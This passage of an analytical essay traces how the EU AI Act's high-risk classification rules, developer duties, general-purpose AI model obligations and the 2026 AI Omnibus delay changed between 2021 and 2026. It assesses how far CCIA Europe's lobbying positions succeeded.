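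The EU amended the Act in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary updated that October. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission also returned to the definition in draft guidelines on high-risk systems and took comments on them until 23 June. The 2025 guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can decide authoritatively whether a lender's logistic regression is AI.

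## How the high-risk rules and developers' duties changed after 2021

If a company's software counts as AI, the company has to find out whether that software is high-risk. The proposal automatically classified every use on the Annex III list as high-risk. The Council and Parliament both exempted harmless systems, as CCIA had wanted, but they used different tests.

### The exceptions in Article 6

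Under the Council's general approach, a listed system was not high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. A program that sorts job applications by date would probably not have been high-risk, but one that ranks the candidates would have been.

Parliament's version treated a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights, judged by how severe, intense, likely and long-lasting its effects were and whom they could affect. A provider that thought its system fell below this threshold had to notify a national authority, which had three months to object.

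In *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act*, a position paper released in July 2023 for the trilogue, CCIA Europe called the two tests complementary and asked negotiators to keep both. It strongly opposed the duty to notify, arguing that EU product law requires approval before sale only for exceptional products such as medicines, that the notices might overload authorities, and that the threat of fines already gave providers a reason to classify their systems honestly.

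The comparison with medicines is exaggerated, because a notice that an authority may object to is much less demanding than a marketing licence. The point about fines is not strong either, because a fine deters only if somebody discovers the mistake, and without a notice an authority might never learn that the system existed. The worry about overload seems more reasonable, since many companies would have sent a notice just to be safe.

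In the 2024 Act, legislators kept the idea of significant risk but tied it to four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarises. A listed system can leave the high-risk category if it meets any one of them: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, documents that decision before launch and registers the system in an EU database. It does not have to wait for an authority to respond, so the Act largely adopts CCIA's position on this point.

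However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their performance at work or their financial situation. Credit scoring is profiling, so a lender's scoring system is high-risk if it counts as AI, however simple the formula. Software that ranks job candidates usually profiles them too. The exceptions therefore help tools that handle documents much more than tools that evaluate people.

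The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring a human to be involved, and several linked programs count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A recruitment tool whose output heavily influences which candidates advance can therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter formally decides, according to DLA Piper's law-firm briefing *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

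CCIA Europe warned in 2023 that the exceptions would be useful only if the Commission published clear guidelines on concrete uses. The Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, it presented only a draft on 19 May and had no formal timetable for adopting it.

### Additions to Annex III

Parliament also wanted to add to the high-risk list the recommender systems of very large online platforms, which choose the posts each user sees, and systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. CCIA listed Facebook and Twitter as members in 2021, so the first addition was aimed at the kind of company it represented.

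CCIA Europe replied that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already required these companies to assess the risks of their recommender systems, including risks to elections. It added that these systems pose no significant risk in themselves and that a provider's size is unrelated to risk.

The complaint about duplication is the best of these, because two laws with different enforcers could easily have imposed conflicting requirements. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no significant risk, since legislators wrote the Digital Services Act's duties because they thought the risks were real. Size also matters, because the same flaw in a recommender system does far more damage on a platform with tens of millions of users than on a small forum.

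Negotiators dropped the recommender systems from the high-risk list and kept the entry on elections. They also added the pricing of life and health insurance, which BEUC had asked for in 2021. They exempted software that detects financial fraud from the entry on credit scoring, a clarification by Parliament that CCIA had supported.

### Routing calls in a call centre

CCIA Europe gave task allocation as an example of an overly broad entry. In July 2023, it described call centres that use AI to send each call to a suitable worker based on language or location, and argued that legislators were about to classify this low-risk use as high-risk by accident.

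Under the proposal, such a program was high-risk, as BSA had complained in 2021.

The Council and Parliament both narrowed the entry to task allocation based on a worker's behaviour, personal traits or characteristics. That may not have helped the call centre, because the languages a worker speaks are arguably a personal characteristic, and CCIA feared that authorities would treat location as behaviour. The Council's exception for accessory outputs would not have helped much either, because the program's output is itself the decision about who takes the call. Parliament's test was more favourable, since sending French-speaking callers to a French speaker hardly threatens anyone's health, safety or rights, but the provider would still have had to notify an authority.

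CCIA Europe suggested replacing "behaviour" with "performance". This would have made it easier to use location, which ride-hailing and delivery apps need to assign jobs. The idea was reasonable for the call centre, but a platform that gives less work to couriers who turn down jobs could have denied that it was judging their performance, even though it was reacting to their behaviour. Legislators kept "behaviour" in the 2024 Act.

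Under the final text, the call centre's provider has a decent case that routing by language is a narrow procedural task. Cuatrecasas says such a task must be clearly defined and purely procedural, with minimal impact on the substantive decision, and gives indexing and document conversion as examples. Matching a Polish-speaking caller with a Polish speaker comes close to that description. But the routing also distributes work among employees, so the provider would be taking some risk by relying on this argument.

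A call-routing program becomes high-risk if it learns from past calls which agents handle complaints best, because it then evaluates each worker's performance, which is profiling. This applies even if the program only decides who picks up the phone. The rule makes good sense when the evaluation also affects pay or promotion, but the Act still covers programs where it doesn't, which are the kind of harmless system CCIA was complaining about.

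### Requirements and checks

Legislators softened the most absolute requirements. Under Article 10 of the 2024 Act, data sets have to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. This is close to the "best efforts" wording that CCIA and its co-signatories suggested in 2021, but somewhat stricter, because compliance depends on what is possible rather than on how hard a company tried. The people overseeing a system must now "properly" understand its relevant capacities and limitations, instead of "fully" understanding them as the Commission had proposed.

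Market surveillance authorities can still demand source code, which the 2021 signatories had opposed. They may do so only if they need the code to check compliance and documents and tests have proved insufficient. They must also protect trade secrets.

The AI Act kept conformity assessment almost unchanged from the Commission's proposal, although CCIA had warned against it in March 2021. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted version of the AI Omnibus, confirms that biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by an outside body.

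### Who is responsible for a high-risk use

CCIA got more of what it asked for on the division of duties between providers and deployers. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that turns a general tool into a high-risk system becomes that system's provider. In the 2021 joint letter's example of an open deepfake detector, a police force that adapted the tool to evaluate evidence would take on the provider's duties, and the original developer would no longer have them for that system.

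The developer must still help. In 2026, legislators specified that this includes sharing documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. They also allowed fines for developers that refuse. But a developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

That exemption resembles one CCIA Europe supported for general-purpose AI in 2023. It is fair to a developer that really does not want such customers, but it is easy to exploit. By adding one sentence to its terms of use, a developer can leave a customer with all the duties but without the documents it needs to meet them.

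Some deployers also received a new duty. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Access Now had wanted such an assessment for every high-risk system.

### General-purpose AI models

The most important change against CCIA's wishes concerned general-purpose AI models, for which the proposal had no separate duties. These models, such as large language models, can be used for many tasks and built into many products.

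The Council wanted general-purpose systems to meet an adapted set of high-risk requirements if customers might put them to high-risk uses. Providers could avoid this by ruling out such uses in good faith. Parliament went further and wanted developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

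CCIA Europe preferred the Council's version but wanted the conformity assessment removed. It argued that the law should regulate uses rather than technologies, and that the Council's wording could cover even simple models that recognise straight lines. It objected that the duties Parliament proposed went far beyond those for high-risk systems. It called the copyright summary impossible because many developers train on the open web. It wanted the deployer to be responsible for transparency and content safety, because the deployer knows how people will use the system. For example, it said these duties should apply to ChatGPT rather than to the model underneath.

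The argument about uses is convincing for a danger that arises from a particular use, such as unfair hiring. It is less convincing for a flaw in the model itself. If a hundred companies build products on one model, only the model's developer can inspect its training data or retrain it. ChatGPT is also an odd example, because OpenAI runs both the service and the model. CCIA's copyright objection would be strong if Parliament had asked for a list of every work instead of a summary.

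Legislators settled on separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. All of them must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. All these duties apply even if the provider rules out high-risk uses.

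These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, finished the month before, sets out how providers can comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses one of the code's commitments, which requires a provider to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The provider must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

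CCIA Europe criticised the code in July 2025 as a disproportionate burden. Naming the people responsible for risk does not seem a heavy demand on a company that can afford to train such a model. The complaint has more merit when it comes to what signatories get in return, because the code does not give them a legal presumption that they comply, as the European Parliament's research service notes. Only harmonised standards, the official technical specifications for an EU law, do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

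### The AI Omnibus

Standards for high-risk systems were late too. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, but Parliament's research service reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CCIA Europe called for a pause in June 2025, and on 19 November the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk duties.

The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it decided that standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case it never did. In its January 2026 position paper, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe*, CCIA Europe called this mechanism "complex and arbitrary" and asked for the duties to start on the final dates instead. If negotiations dragged on, it wanted the Commission to put the delay into a separate proposal.

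Parliament approved the agreed text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Start date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
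| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

CCIA got the fixed dates it had asked for, although the dates came from the Commission. Legislators also narrowed the term "safety component", which CCIA and its co-signatories had called open to interpretation in 2021. AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Companies that meet the cybersecurity requirements of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, do not have to prove their cybersecurity compliance again under the AI Act.

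Several of CCIA Europe's other requests failed. It wanted the four conditions in Article 6(3) to be examples, so that a provider could claim an exception for any system without significant risk, but legislators left the list closed. It wanted the lighter paperwork extended to everyone, but they limited it to small and mid-sized companies. It also asked for 12 more months before any provider had to mark AI-generated content. Legislators gave four, until 2 December 2026, and only for systems already on the market.

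Providers that claim an exception under Article 6(3) no longer have to summarise their reasons when they register in the EU database, though authorities can still request the full assessment. The change saves providers little work, since they still have to write the assessment, and it makes dubious claims harder for outsiders to spot.

The first argument against the delay is that it leaves the people the rules should protect without that protection for longer. Someone wrongly rejected by hiring software in early 2027, for example, won't be covered by the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. Another argument is that companies that prepared for August 2026 gain nothing from being ready on time.

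A less obvious drawback of the delay is that it gave companies 16 more months to launch Annex III systems that may avoid the high-risk requirements for years. High-risk systems on the market before the duties start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, and the European Union clarified in 2026 that this also covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption will matter more for systems that can stay the same for a long time, such as credit formulas, than for software that providers redesign often.

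Legislators justified the delay by saying that missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities would significantly raise the cost of compliance. By October 2026 the standards bodies had still published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. But legislators also postponed some duties that depend much less on standards, such as keeping logs and giving deployers clear instructions.

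The law also disappointed people who consider the Act too strict. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so the EU had only gained time. She is largely right about how little the core requirements for Annex III systems changed. Providers got longer to prepare, but the duties that begin in December 2027 will be much the same as those adopted in 2024.
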